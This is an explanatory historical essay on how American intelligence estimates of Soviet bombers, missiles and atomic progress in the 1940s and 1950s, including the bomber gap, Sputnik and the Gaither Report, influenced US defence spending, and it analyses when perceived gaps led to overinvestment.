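# Sputnik, the Missile Gap and How Perceived Soviet Progress Drove American Investment

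## How the United States judged Soviet progress and decided what to spend

During the Cold War, the United States several times raised its spending on weapons, science and space after the Soviet Union made, or seemed to make, rapid technical progress. The most famous case followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Over the next four years, many American officials and politicians believed there was a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. These rockets could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other.

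In their February 1960 estimate, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. The actual number was four, according to a declassified history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. A launcher is a completed site from which a crew can fire one missile, so counting launchers measures usable force better than counting missiles built. By 1961 the United States had more ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union did.

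A perceived gap is the lead or lag that decision-makers believe their side has relative to a rival, whether or not it is real. An effort surge is a large, fast rise in the money, people or production devoted to a technology after news of a rival's progress. It is harder to show that a perceived gap caused an effort surge than to show that a count of Soviet weapons was wrong, because American budgets depended on much besides intelligence and some Soviet progress was real.

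### Deterrence, bombers and missiles

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. For most of the 1950s, both sides relied on long-range bombers for this threat. Bombers needed hours to reach their targets, and fighters and guns could shoot some of them down. An ICBM needed about half an hour, and the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* notes that there was no defence against one in flight. In 1960, officials in the Executive Office of the President wrote that the threat would shift gradually from mostly bombers to mainly ICBMs in the early part of the decade.

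The speed of Soviet missiles mattered because American bombers were vulnerable on the ground. Missiles that arrived before the bombers took off might destroy the means of retaliation, and deterrence would then fail. This made it important to have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of Soviet launchers mattered so much. Suppose that the whole retaliatory force is at 100 bases, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. With 100 missiles, one for each base, the attacker should expect 50 bases to survive. With 200 missiles, two for each base, the expected number falls to 25, and with 400 to about six. Accuracy matters as much as quantity. If each missile had a four-in-five chance of destroying its target, the attacker should expect only four bases to survive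 200 missiles.

In February 1960, US intelligence agencies judged that even if the Soviet Union attacked with complete surprise and perfect timing, it would have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, from at least some aircraft carriers and missile submarines at sea, and from whatever else survived the first salvo. They regarded 1961 as the Soviet Union's best opportunity to gain an advantage by deploying ICBMs quickly. After that, according to the State Department text, the United States would have more missile sites hardened against blast, and the Soviet Union would need many more missiles to threaten them. If this reasoning was right, it mattered a good deal whether the Soviet Union would have tens or hundreds of ICBMs in 1961.

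### Who wrote the estimates

The February 1960 projection was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the American intelligence agencies. Participants included the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy, Air Force and Joint Staff.

In the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, Kent, who chaired the board, describes how national estimates were written. The intelligence agencies sent in contributions, a small CIA office wrote a draft, and the board revised it. Agency representatives then went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, and their chiefs gave final clearance at a meeting chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, but the large papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months.

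The Director of Central Intelligence made the final judgement. The other intelligence chiefs could not outvote him, but an agency that still objected could record its dissent in a footnote. In February 1960 the Air Force's intelligence chief used a footnote to reject the view that Soviet leaders would be content with a force large enough for deterrence and pre-emptive attack. He believed they wanted "decisive military superiority", so he projected a larger force.

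Kent could not remember a dispute between agencies in which one side lacked relevant information that the other had. The agencies differed in their judgement of things that nobody yet knew or could know. He thought some dissents seemed to come from the dissenting service's budget for that year. For example, when the Air Force wanted research money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it objected to any suggestion that the Soviet Union was unenthusiastic about such a project. Kent conceded that this inference was perhaps unfair, and added that officers who had spent their careers equating their service with national security were often sincere. Service interest also cannot fully explain the high missile estimates, because in February 1960 the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had no missiles to buy, joined the Air Force in favouring the upper end of the range.

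Even agreed wording could mislead. In 1951 the board called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent recalled in the CIA volume that when he polled the board's members, one put the odds at 80 to 20 in favour of an attack and another at 80 to 20 against. A president or senator reading the phrase could not tell which odds were meant.

### From an estimate to an appropriation

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) did not commit any money. In this period the president sent Congress a budget request each January for the fiscal year beginning on 1 July, after the White House had trimmed the armed services' requests. House and Senate committees held hearings and could cut or add to the president's request. Both chambers then had to pass the same appropriations bill, and the president had to sign it. If he needed more money before the next budget, he could ask for a supplemental appropriation.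 If Congress voted more than he wanted, he could sometimes leave the extra money unspent.

A perceived gap could therefore influence the budget process at several points. A president might enlarge his own request because he believed the estimate, or because he expected Congress to believe a more alarming one. Members of Congress could also conduct their own inquiries. In 1956 a Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington heard 100 witnesses in 63 sessions on whether appropriations for airpower were adequate, according to *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Opponents of the administration also obtained leaked intelligence and used it to discredit President Eisenhower, according to Bird and Bird. The people who pressed hardest for money did not always have the fullest information, and an explanation of any increase has to establish whose belief led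 to it.

### What Soviet secrecy left visible

Foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union, and Soviet citizens who spoke to them risked the attention of the secret police. For most of the 1950s, Western agencies had no well-placed agents with access to the missile programme, though they could see what the Soviet government chose to display. General Nathan Twining led an American air delegation to the Soviet Union in June 1956. One of his aims, he told the president in *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force*, was to measure Soviet air strength as far as "the conditions imposed by our hosts would allow". A flypast or a parade proved that a weapon existed but gave a poor indication of how many more the Soviets had.

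Missile tests were harder to hide. Radar can track a rocket in flight, and others can intercept the data it radios to its builders. The United States used radar in Turkey to monitor the test range at Kapustin Yar, and in August 1957 the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the ICBM test site in Kazakhstan. In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators that about a fifth of the ICBM tests failed after launch, but that the CIA did not know how many missiles had failed on the pad.

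Production and deployment were harder to judge because factories gave off no such signals and the U-2 never covered most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have placed missiles. In early 1960, CIA analysts had not identified any deployed Soviet ICBM sites. Later that year, the agencies admitted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on long-range attack that they had "no direct evidence" of the present or planned rate of production.

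The absence of sightings did not reassure anyone who already expected a large force, since the missiles might be in a region that no camera had photographed. Bird and Bird describe the task as proving a negative, because only coverage of all the potential launch areas could show that widespread deployment had not taken place. Until satellites supplied that coverage, analysts inferred what they could not observe. Part of the February 1960 judgement rested on calculations of how many ICBMs Soviet planners would need for various purposes. Other papers estimated what a rival could build if it tried, and hurried readers could easily mistake these capability estimates for predictions of what it would probably build.

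### The Soviet atomic test of August 1949

Officials had already learned to distrust low estimates because intelligence analysts had underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's forerunner expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The CIA's July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by the Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later, almost four years before the date they thought most likely.

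Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the error to analysts' confidence in pre-war geological surveys, which showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union. Analysts assumed that the shortage would hold the programme back. They also based their timetable on the American wartime project, and so made too little allowance for Soviet espionage, captured German scientists and the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

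Better evidence was available in 1947, when a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported monthly shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. This suggested that the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts noticed that this conflicted with the geological evidence, which they trusted more. Steury observes that further analysis had made their forecasts more precise but less accurate.

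The United States learned of the test because an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September collected radioactive dust on its filters. President Truman announced the finding on 23 September. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency's estimate had been off by "a few months". The chairman read out the mid-1953 date, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate", as Burr (2009) recounts. By the end of 1950 the CIA had abolished the office responsible, and critics cited the wrong forecast more often than any other specific failing. A second shock came in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

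Estimates of Soviet atomic strength were soon too high. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the CIA estimated in a memorandum of August 1950 that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs available for use against the United States, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. NSC 68, the April 1950 policy paper that called for a massive increase in military spending, relied on an agreed forecast of 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954, which also proved too high. The CIA had judged that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. NSC 68 disregarded that judgement, and the CIA abandoned it two months later under pressure from the military services and the State Department.

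Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, explains such choices by noting that underestimating the worst threat might lead to defeat, while officials believed that overestimating it would at worst mean paying for more insurance than the country needed. Career incentives also favored overestimating, since Congress had just shown that forecasting a danger too late could damage a career.

This attitude also had sources older than the 1949 test. Memories of Pearl Harbor had shaped the CIA from its foundation, and Verrier, in *Overestimating Soviet Airpower*, dates American exaggeration of Soviet air strength to the early 1940s. Despite the fear of surprise, some estimates were too low. Garthoff lists several from the 1950s, including one of Soviet medium bombers between 1954 and 1957, as well as overestimates of submarines and of an aircraft carrier force. Some of the money spent because of this fear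 went towards better intelligence. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study how to prevent surprise attack. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, notes that collection on Soviet strategic weapons drew most of the resources for improving intelligence in these years, citing the U-2 and CORONA, the first American photographic spy satellite. Satellite photographs eventually disproved the missile gap.

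### Three questions about each case

People often tell the story of the missile gap as if one false number had led directly to a wasteful arms programme. That account runs together three questions with separate answers:

- Was the Soviet progress real?
- Did the perceived gap cause the American spending?
- Was the spending more than the true Soviet position called for?

The atomic bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was real and helped prompt NSC 68, but its existence does not show how large a military budget the United States needed, because a country can spend too much in response to a real advance. Spending that coincides with a false alarm can also be spending that would have happened anyway.

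Overinvestment here means spending beyond what the same decision-makers would have chosen had they known the rival's true position. If S(b) is the sum they would choose when they hold belief b about the rival, then

overinvestment = S(perceived position) − S(true position).

Budget records show what a government spent, but historians have to infer what it would have spent had it known its rival's true strength. For example, a government plans 100 missiles, hears that its rival will soon have 200, and buys 150. The rival turns out to have four. If the government would have kept to its plan had it known this, it bought 50 missiles too many. If it would have cut the plan to 60, it bought 90 too many. If it would have bought 150 anyway, to satisfy its air force or its legislature, it did not overinvest in this sense, even though the alarm was false and the purchase may have been unwise.

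Three kinds of evidence can help show what the United States would have spent had it judged Soviet progress accurately: the plans that existed before the alarming news, the advice of people who had better information at the time, and what officials did once they learned the truth. The last is often the most informative, though a government may also continue a programme because cancelling it would be embarrassing or expensive.

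Garthoff criticises American estimators for treating Soviet intentions and forces as fixed, when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to American programmes. Economists who model arms races as contests also account for such reactions, because each side's best level of effort depends on the other's. An American build-up against missiles that did not exist could give the Soviet Union a reason to build them, so a large Soviet force several years later is weak evidence that the original spending was justified.

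## The bomber gap, 1954–1957

In the mid-1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. Historians call this mistake the bomber gap, and it was the first of the famous false alarms about Soviet progress. The Soviet Union already had about a thousand medium bombers, but in practice these could reach most American targets only on one-way missions. The alarm began with a real aircraft, a new four-engined jet that Western air forces called the Bison. It looked comparable to the B-52, the American heavy bomber then entering service.

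### From ten aircraft to several hundred

A single Bison jet bomber appeared at Moscow's 1954 May Day parade. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, American intelligence agencies projected that year that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. They assumed that Soviet designers would advance in orderly stages, as American designers had, starting from a copy of the wartime B-29.

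Rehearsals for the 1955 parade upset this timetable, because Western observers saw as many as ten Bisons flying in formation. A briefing prepared for the National Security Council on 27 April, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), sets out what the Air Force made of the sighting:

1. Ten aircraft in the air at once meant that at least 17 existed, since an air force can rarely fly every aircraft it owns.
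2. For 17 to exist by April, the factory must have begun series production in August 1954, about a year earlier than analysts had expected.
3. A production line that started then would complete 55 aircraft by the end of 1955.
4. By the end of 1957 it would reach a peak of 13 a month and would have built 247 in all.

Until then, analysts had expected only 50 Bisons to be in service by mid-1957. The ten aircraft seen over Moscow were the only observation behind the new estimate, and the rest of it assumed a factory working normally towards a large order. The CIA history suggests that these ten were probably all the Bisons built so far. If so, the other seven did not exist, and the Air Force had no basis for the production curve it drew from them.

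The rehearsals also revealed a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear. The analysts who prepared the briefing could not explain it, because they thought the Soviet Union needed tankers to refuel the Bison more urgently than another bomber. They did not conclude that the Bison programme might be in trouble.

In March 1956 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). They estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear heavy bombers that January, and projected that it would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. To reach those totals, Soviet factories would have had to add about 15 heavy bombers a month for three and a half years.

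The agencies admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force with a confidence "that satisfies us", so they relied on a judgement about what Soviet leaders would need. They reasoned that those leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and, because missiles would not be ready in time to do most of this, would put substantial effort into building bombers. The agencies listed several ways this could prove wrong, including that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles, which, according to the CIA history, it had done by the late 1950s.

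### The air show of July 1955

Many accounts trace the gap to the Aviation Day display near Moscow in July 1955, but they disagree about what flew. In the CIA version, ten Bisons circled the reviewing stand in different formations and looked like at least 20, from which analysts inferred a total of up to 40. Michael Krepon writes in *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that ten Bears and Bisons passed six times, so observers believed they had seen 60. In a third version, common in popular histories, ten Bisons flew past, turned out of sight and came back with eight more, making an apparent 28.

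The CIA version best fits the documents of the time. Doubling an apparent 20 aircraft to allow for those not flying gives the 40 Bisons in the estimate for January 1956. Doubling 60 would have given 120 heavy bombers, but the agencies credited the Soviet Union with only about 75 of both types combined. Analysts therefore probably did not accept a count of 60, though the calculation is too rough to rule out 28.

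Krepon treats the display as a planned deception that had its "intended effect". The CIA history says only that people later attributed the crisis to Soviet deception. Neither cites a Soviet order or testimony from anyone who took part. The Soviet government surely wanted to impress its visitors, since it seems to have flown every Bison it had. But aircraft at air shows often circle and pass again, and it remains unproven that the government meant foreigners to count the same ones twice. The error began before the July display. More than two months earlier, the Air Force had derived its figure of 247 from ten aircraft that were all in the air at once.

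### How the forecasts rose and fell

The table shows how many heavy bombers American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have in service. The figures combine Bisons and Bears, except for the 1954 forecast, which covers only jet heavy bombers. The 1957 and 1958 figures include tankers.

| Date of estimate | For 1957 | For 1959 | For 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | – | about 100 | – |
| March 1956 | – | about 700 | – |
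| Later in 1956 | about 220 | – | about 800 |
| November 1957 | 90–150 | 250–450 | 400–600 |
| 1958 | – | 100–150 | 100–200 |
| Actual force | about 65–85 | at most about 200 | at most about 200 |

The actual figure for 1957 is an estimate the Board of National Estimates made that May. The ceiling of 200 is based on eventual production. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA history, and kept about 100 Bears in long-range service. Some reference works count about 125 Bisons, which would raise the ceiling slightly.

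By May 1957 the board knew that its forecasts had gone wrong. In a memorandum, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), it estimated that operational units had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, whereas the agencies had projected 90 and 130 by the middle of the year. It acknowledged that this called into question the forecast of 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. But it advised against an immediate correction, because several more months of evidence would give a better picture and it did not want to revise the bomber figures separately from the other military forecasts. The forecast of 800 therefore remained the agreed national estimate until November.

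In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared the November 1957 estimate with its 1958 replacement. The services had split over the bomber figures in 1957. The Air Force wanted the totals to represent bombers alone, without tankers. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the totals were too high, and the Navy favoured the lower end of the range. This split fits Sherman Kent's suspicion about budgets, since the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, but the sceptical services were also right on this occasion. By 1958 the agencies had concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided against a rapid build-up with the existing models.

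*Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), a study of British intelligence on Soviet bombers and missiles, found that British analysts did not inflate their estimates of the long-range bomber fleet as the Americans did. Scarce evidence therefore did not make a high estimate inevitable. But the number of long-range bombers mattered less to Britain, which Soviet medium bombers could already reach.

### The Symington hearings and the extra money

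Senator Stuart Symington's subcommittee opened its airpower hearings in April 1956, when forecasts of Soviet bomber strength were near their highest. Symington, a Democrat, had been the first Secretary of the Air Force and hoped to become president. In *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956), a CIA presentation prepared for the subcommittee, Director of Central Intelligence Allen Dulles estimated that the Soviets had about 90 heavy bombers and would have 700 by mid-1959. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's chief of staff testified that he had asked for six more wings of heavy bombers, or about 300 B-52s, and that his request had been held up in the Joint Chiefs of Staff for months.

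General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, the American long-range bomber force, gave the starkest warning. Arms Control Wonk quotes his testimony that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 on and might therefore feel that it should attack. He also said that within a few years it would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s, according to *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. The national estimate did not support that ratio. It projected 400 Bisons by mid-1959, while the Air Force's published schedule called for 500 B-52s by 1958. For LeMay's ratio to hold, American production would have had to fall far behind schedule, Soviet production would have had to exceed even the inflated forecast, or both.

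Democratic senators proposed adding $1.16 billion to Air Force funds, about 3 per cent of Eisenhower's $34.9 billion defence budget. Republicans offered $500 million, most of it for B-52s, so by June the parties were arguing about how much to add. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called the Democratic increase "phony" and said he would have asked for the money if he had thought it necessary. He argued that the B-52 flew much higher and farther than the Bison. He also said the Soviet Union had no tankers to refuel its bombers in flight, so the Bison could reach only a limited number of American targets except on one-way missions. His objection to treating the two bombers as equals would have held even if the forecast numbers had been right. According to the CIA history, the Soviet air force apparently never considered the Bison satisfactory, and by the end of the 1960s it had withdrawn about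 half of them from service as bombers.

On 26 June the Senate voted 47 to 42 against an amendment to cut funds for aircraft and Air Force operations, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > Senate > Vote 172*. The Press' editorial *U.S. Vote For Air Power* (1956) put the increase that the Senate voted at nearly $1 billion, and noted that in an election year congressmen usually cut a president's spending requests to show voters that they were careful with taxes.

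### What the U-2 changed

Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, while the Senate debated funding, U-2 spy planes made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force believed the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. The planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and interpreters found no Bisons at any of them, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. Dulles later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography. The CIA's historians consider that an understatement, because the White House used the evidence to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s.

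The photographs probably mattered less to that refusal than this account suggests. The request for 300 bombers had stalled in the Joint Chiefs before the first flight, and Wilson dismissed the Senate's increase on 21 June, one day after the flights began and long before interpreters had finished their work. Eisenhower's administration had also been holding defence spending to about $35 billion a year. The pictures gave the White House firmer grounds for a decision it was already leaning towards.

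The U-2 photographs did not immediately settle the question of the bomber gap inside the government. They showed no Bisons at nine bases where analysts had expected them, but they did not provide a count of the whole fleet, and Eisenhower suspended the flights over the Soviet Union after Moscow protested. Secrecy slowed the correction further. The CIA's Office of Security granted access to the photographs position by position and kept the information out of CIA publications, so many of the analysts who could have used it never saw it. This helps explain why the agencies were still forecasting 400 to 600 heavy bombers more than a year after the first flights. When the U-2 returned to Soviet airspace, missile sites became its most important targets.

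The administration could not publicly explain why its bomber figures were changing without exposing the U-2 flights. The CIA began issuing new Bison production figures in November 1956 without identifying their source. According to the CIA history, some members of Congress who did not know about the U-2 suspected that either the earlier estimates had been inflated to win money for the Air Force or the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. In February 1957, about six months after the interpreters had finished with the photographs, Air & Space Forces Magazine printed the Symington subcommittee's findings, including that the Soviet Union had more jet heavy bombers than the United States and was building them faster.

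### How much of the American bomber fleet the gap explains

The American bomber buildup began before the bomber gap scare, although some popular accounts present the whole force of the later 1950s, more than 2,500 aircraft at its peak, as a response to the imagined Soviet fleet. Most of those aircraft were B-47 medium bombers, which the Air Force began to deploy in 1953, a year before anyone in the West saw a Bison. While Thomas Finletter was Air Force Secretary, TIME reported that Boeing had orders to prepare for full-scale production of the B-52 before the first test model had left its hangar. Finletter left office in January 1953. According to Arms Control Wonk, a commission under Finletter had already called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable in 1948, before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Symington's subcommittee credited existing American strength to contracts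 let "many years ago". Symington had reason to praise the Truman years, when he ran the Air Force, but the dates of the orders support the subcommittee's explanation.

The bomber gap affected the timetable for B-52 production. In mid-1955, after weeks of conflicting reports about Soviet air power and probably before the July air show, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott announced that production would speed up by 35 per cent. TIME reported that the planned force of 500 B-52s would be complete in 1958 instead of 1959.

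Shortly before the Symington hearings, Wilson raised the B-52 production goal again, from 17 a month to 20. Boeing was then building about six a month, according to TIME's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*. In 1957 Wilson declared that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production and cut the goal to 15. He also had reason to slow down because an improved B-52 was being tested and a newer bomber, the B-58, was close to production. The factories had never come near 20 a month, so the increase to 20 probably produced few extra aircraft. Wilson made the same cut to the goal for jet tankers, although Boeing was delivering only two or three a month and the Air Force was seriously short of them.

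The overinvestment that can be traced to the gap with some confidence is therefore the cost of speeding up the first 500 B-52s, plus any of the Senate's extra money that bought aircraft the Air Force would not otherwise have bought. Boeing eventually built almost 750 B-52s, about 250 more than the 1955 plan and close to the 300 extra that the Air Force had wanted in 1956. The last of them arrived in 1962, four years after the agencies had cut their forecasts to nearly the correct level. In June 1959 the CIA's *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959), a briefing to the National Security Council, described Soviet output of heavy bombers as still very low. The United States kept taking delivery of B-52s for three more years, which suggests that it wanted most of these later aircraft for reasons other than a Soviet lead in bombers.

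## Sputnik and the American response, 1957–1958

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit. Six days later, the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, met to discuss another subject. Alarm was shifting from bombers to rockets when Allen Dulles mentioned at the meeting that American intelligence had seen fewer Soviet heavy bombers on airfields than it had expected.

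### What the two launches proved

Sputnik was a metal sphere 22 inches across that weighed 184 pounds and circled the earth about every 90 minutes. Sputnik II, which followed on 3 November, weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a 2024 history of Eisenhower's presidency (Cornell University Press), puts the thrust needed to lift Sputnik II at 500,000 pounds or more, enough to send an ICBM 5,000 miles. Some American officials had doubted the Soviet government's announcement in late August of a successful ICBM test, but the satellites removed most of the doubt about range.

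Unlike a satellite, however, a warhead must come back through the atmosphere without burning up, land near its target and explode. Neither Sputnik tested any of this. Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the first launch proved Soviet rockets had "a very powerful thrust", but that he knew nothing about their accuracy and so nothing about their usefulness in war (*The President's News Conference*, 1957).

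The launches also did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had. A missile force needs factories, launch sites and trained crews, and a successful test of one rocket is not evidence of any of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first Soviet ICBM did not go on combat duty until January 1960, four months after the first American one became operational. The size of the Soviet rocket was partly a sign of technical weakness. According to the Cornell chapter, Soviet engineers needed a very powerful rocket to lift their equipment because they could not yet miniaturise their instruments or make light alloys.

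Still, American officials had good reason to rate Soviet engineering more highly than they had in September. On 10 October, Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the National Security Council that the Soviets were more advanced in long-range rocketry than the United States had believed, according to the council's minutes (National Security Council, 1957).

### What Eisenhower already knew

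Dulles told the same meeting that the launch had not come as a surprise. In November 1956 the intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to orbit a satellite any time after November 1957. The launch came a month before that date, but the minutes do not record anyone mentioning this.

Eisenhower also knew that the United States could have launched a satellite first. On 8 October Quarles told him there was "no doubt" that the Army's Redstone rocket could have orbited one a year or more earlier. In September 1956 a Redstone-based rocket had reached an altitude of 682 miles and travelled 3,350 miles. According to Cornell University Press, officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put a satellite in the nose cone.

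The administration had chosen a new Navy rocket, Vanguard, to launch its satellite so that the work would not interfere with the missile programmes and scientists could share the results openly. It also wanted to establish that satellites could pass over any country without permission. Quarles observed on 10 October that the Soviets had helped with this, because Sputnik had flown over almost every nation and none had protested. The precedent was valuable because the Air Force was already working on a reconnaissance satellite. In public, Eisenhower said satellites would not be able to observe the ground for a long time.

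The president also had U-2 photographs, though he could not mention them. The planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so the photographs could not have shown all that the Cornell chapter says they did, namely that the Soviets were still testing their ICBM and had made no preparations to deploy it. Still, they gave him stronger evidence for staying calm than his critics had for their alarm.

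The public reaction surprised Eisenhower because he had approved the satellite as basic research, not as an entry in a race. The approved cost had risen from $22 million to $110 million as the scientists added instruments and tracking stations, but he told reporters that nobody had asked for "one nickel" to speed it up. Advisers had told him more than once that the first satellite would bring a great psychological advantage, but he had not seen that as a reason to hurry. Congress had also spent much of 1957 cutting his defence request, so he had little reason to expect that some of the same legislators would soon accuse him of underfunding the armed forces.

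At the 10 October meeting, Eisenhower asked everyone who might face Congress or the press to say that the government had a good plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against drawing the whole scientific community into a race to do everything before the Russians.

### The press, the Senate and Vanguard

Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the airpower hearings of 1956, called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's spending cuts. Senator Henry Jackson proclaimed "a week of shame and danger". The *New York Post* described the United States as better at making washing machines than sputniks. Time's *The Race to Come* pointed out that the Congress now condemning Eisenhower for skimping had just cut his defence budget by about $2 billion.

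Accounts differ on how far the public shared this alarm. The Eisenhower Library describes Americans as reacting with a great deal of fear, and on 7 November Eisenhower told his advisers he had heard that fear had spread through the population. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that politicians and journalists created the crisis and that most people did not panic. A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson supports him. It found that 95 per cent of Americans knew of Sputnik, but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80 per cent thought the United States was at least level or would soon catch up. Robinson collected some of the data after the first American satellite launch, which may have made the answers calmer. Eisenhower's approval in Gallup's poll fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, but a struggling economy and the school desegregation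 crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, also hurt him. Robinson concluded that Sputnik had not lowered his approval any further.

Politicians and interested groups acted on their own account, so the policy response did not depend on public panic. Scientists saw a chance for research grants. Large defence contractors were complaining of late payment, and Eisenhower was angry that they used publicity men, paid partly out of government contracts, to spread "scare stories". According to the State Department record, he talked on 23 October of bypassing the contractors and dealing directly with their subcontractors.

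Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on satellites and missiles on 25 November 1957. He and Symington were both likely contenders for the 1960 Democratic nomination, and Johnson kept control of the hearings by holding them in his own subcommittee. He tried to look bipartisan but made sweeping claims, telling Democratic senators on 7 January 1958 that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth".

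The administration also embarrassed itself. Eisenhower had promised a satellite launch in December, and reporters gathered in Florida to watch the countdown. After one widely publicised postponement, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles begged the National Security Council to stop announcing launch times in advance. According to minutes published by NASA, he said the publicity had had "a terrible effect" on foreign relations. On 6 December Vanguard exploded on the launch pad. The Army's rocket launched Explorer, the first American satellite, on the night of 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Vanguard succeeded in March.

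### The Gaither Report

In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, Eisenhower asked for a study of a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters against nuclear attack. H. Rowan Gaither led the panel until illness forced him to step back in September. More than 90 people worked on the study, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The panel presented it to the National Security Council on 7 November, four days after the launch of Sputnik II.

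Cornell University Press says the panel went beyond its instructions by studying offensive weapons as well as civil defence. But the panel wrote in its report, reprinted by the Joint Committee on Defense Production as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), that it had also been asked to examine the deterrent value of American retaliatory forces.

The Gaither Report began with the Soviet economy, which it estimated was just over a third the size of the American one but growing 50 percent faster. It estimated that the Soviet Union already spent about $57 billion a year on its armed forces and heavy industry, roughly as much as the United States. If Soviet military spending kept rising as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed flat, Soviet spending could be double America's within a decade. The panel judged that the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us" in developing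 ICBMs and that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. In a footnote, it conceded that it could not know any of its figures for Soviet weapons precisely.

The panel gave highest priority to strengthening the retaliatory force. It wanted to raise the first deployment of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and that of intermediate-range missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from allied territory, from 60 to 240. It also wanted faster work on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and better protection for bombers. These measures would cost $19 billion over fiscal years 1959 to 1963. Fallout shelters, stronger air defences and missile defences would cost another $25 billion. The extra spending would peak at $11.9 billion in 1961, equal to almost a third of the existing $38 billion defence budget.

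Some of the panel's advice was sound regardless of Soviet progress on missiles. After the council meeting, Robert Sprague, who had taken over from Gaither, gave Eisenhower secret information in his office. It showed that on a recent day when American bombers were not on alert, relatively few could have taken off within the likely warning time. Soviet bombers could already have exploited that weakness. But the panel justified the 600 ICBMs as a match for "Russia's expected early ICBM capability", which did not arrive when the panel feared it would.

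Eisenhower had heard the panel's main findings on 4 November and doubted the most alarming ones. He thought the bomber force was stronger than the panel suggested, because overseas bases let the United States threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. According to the State Department record, he placed the truly critical period five years ahead. He favoured dispersing the bombers and gave shelters a low priority. He worried most about keeping up public support for a long effort "without hysteria", because he thought Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years but not indefinitely.

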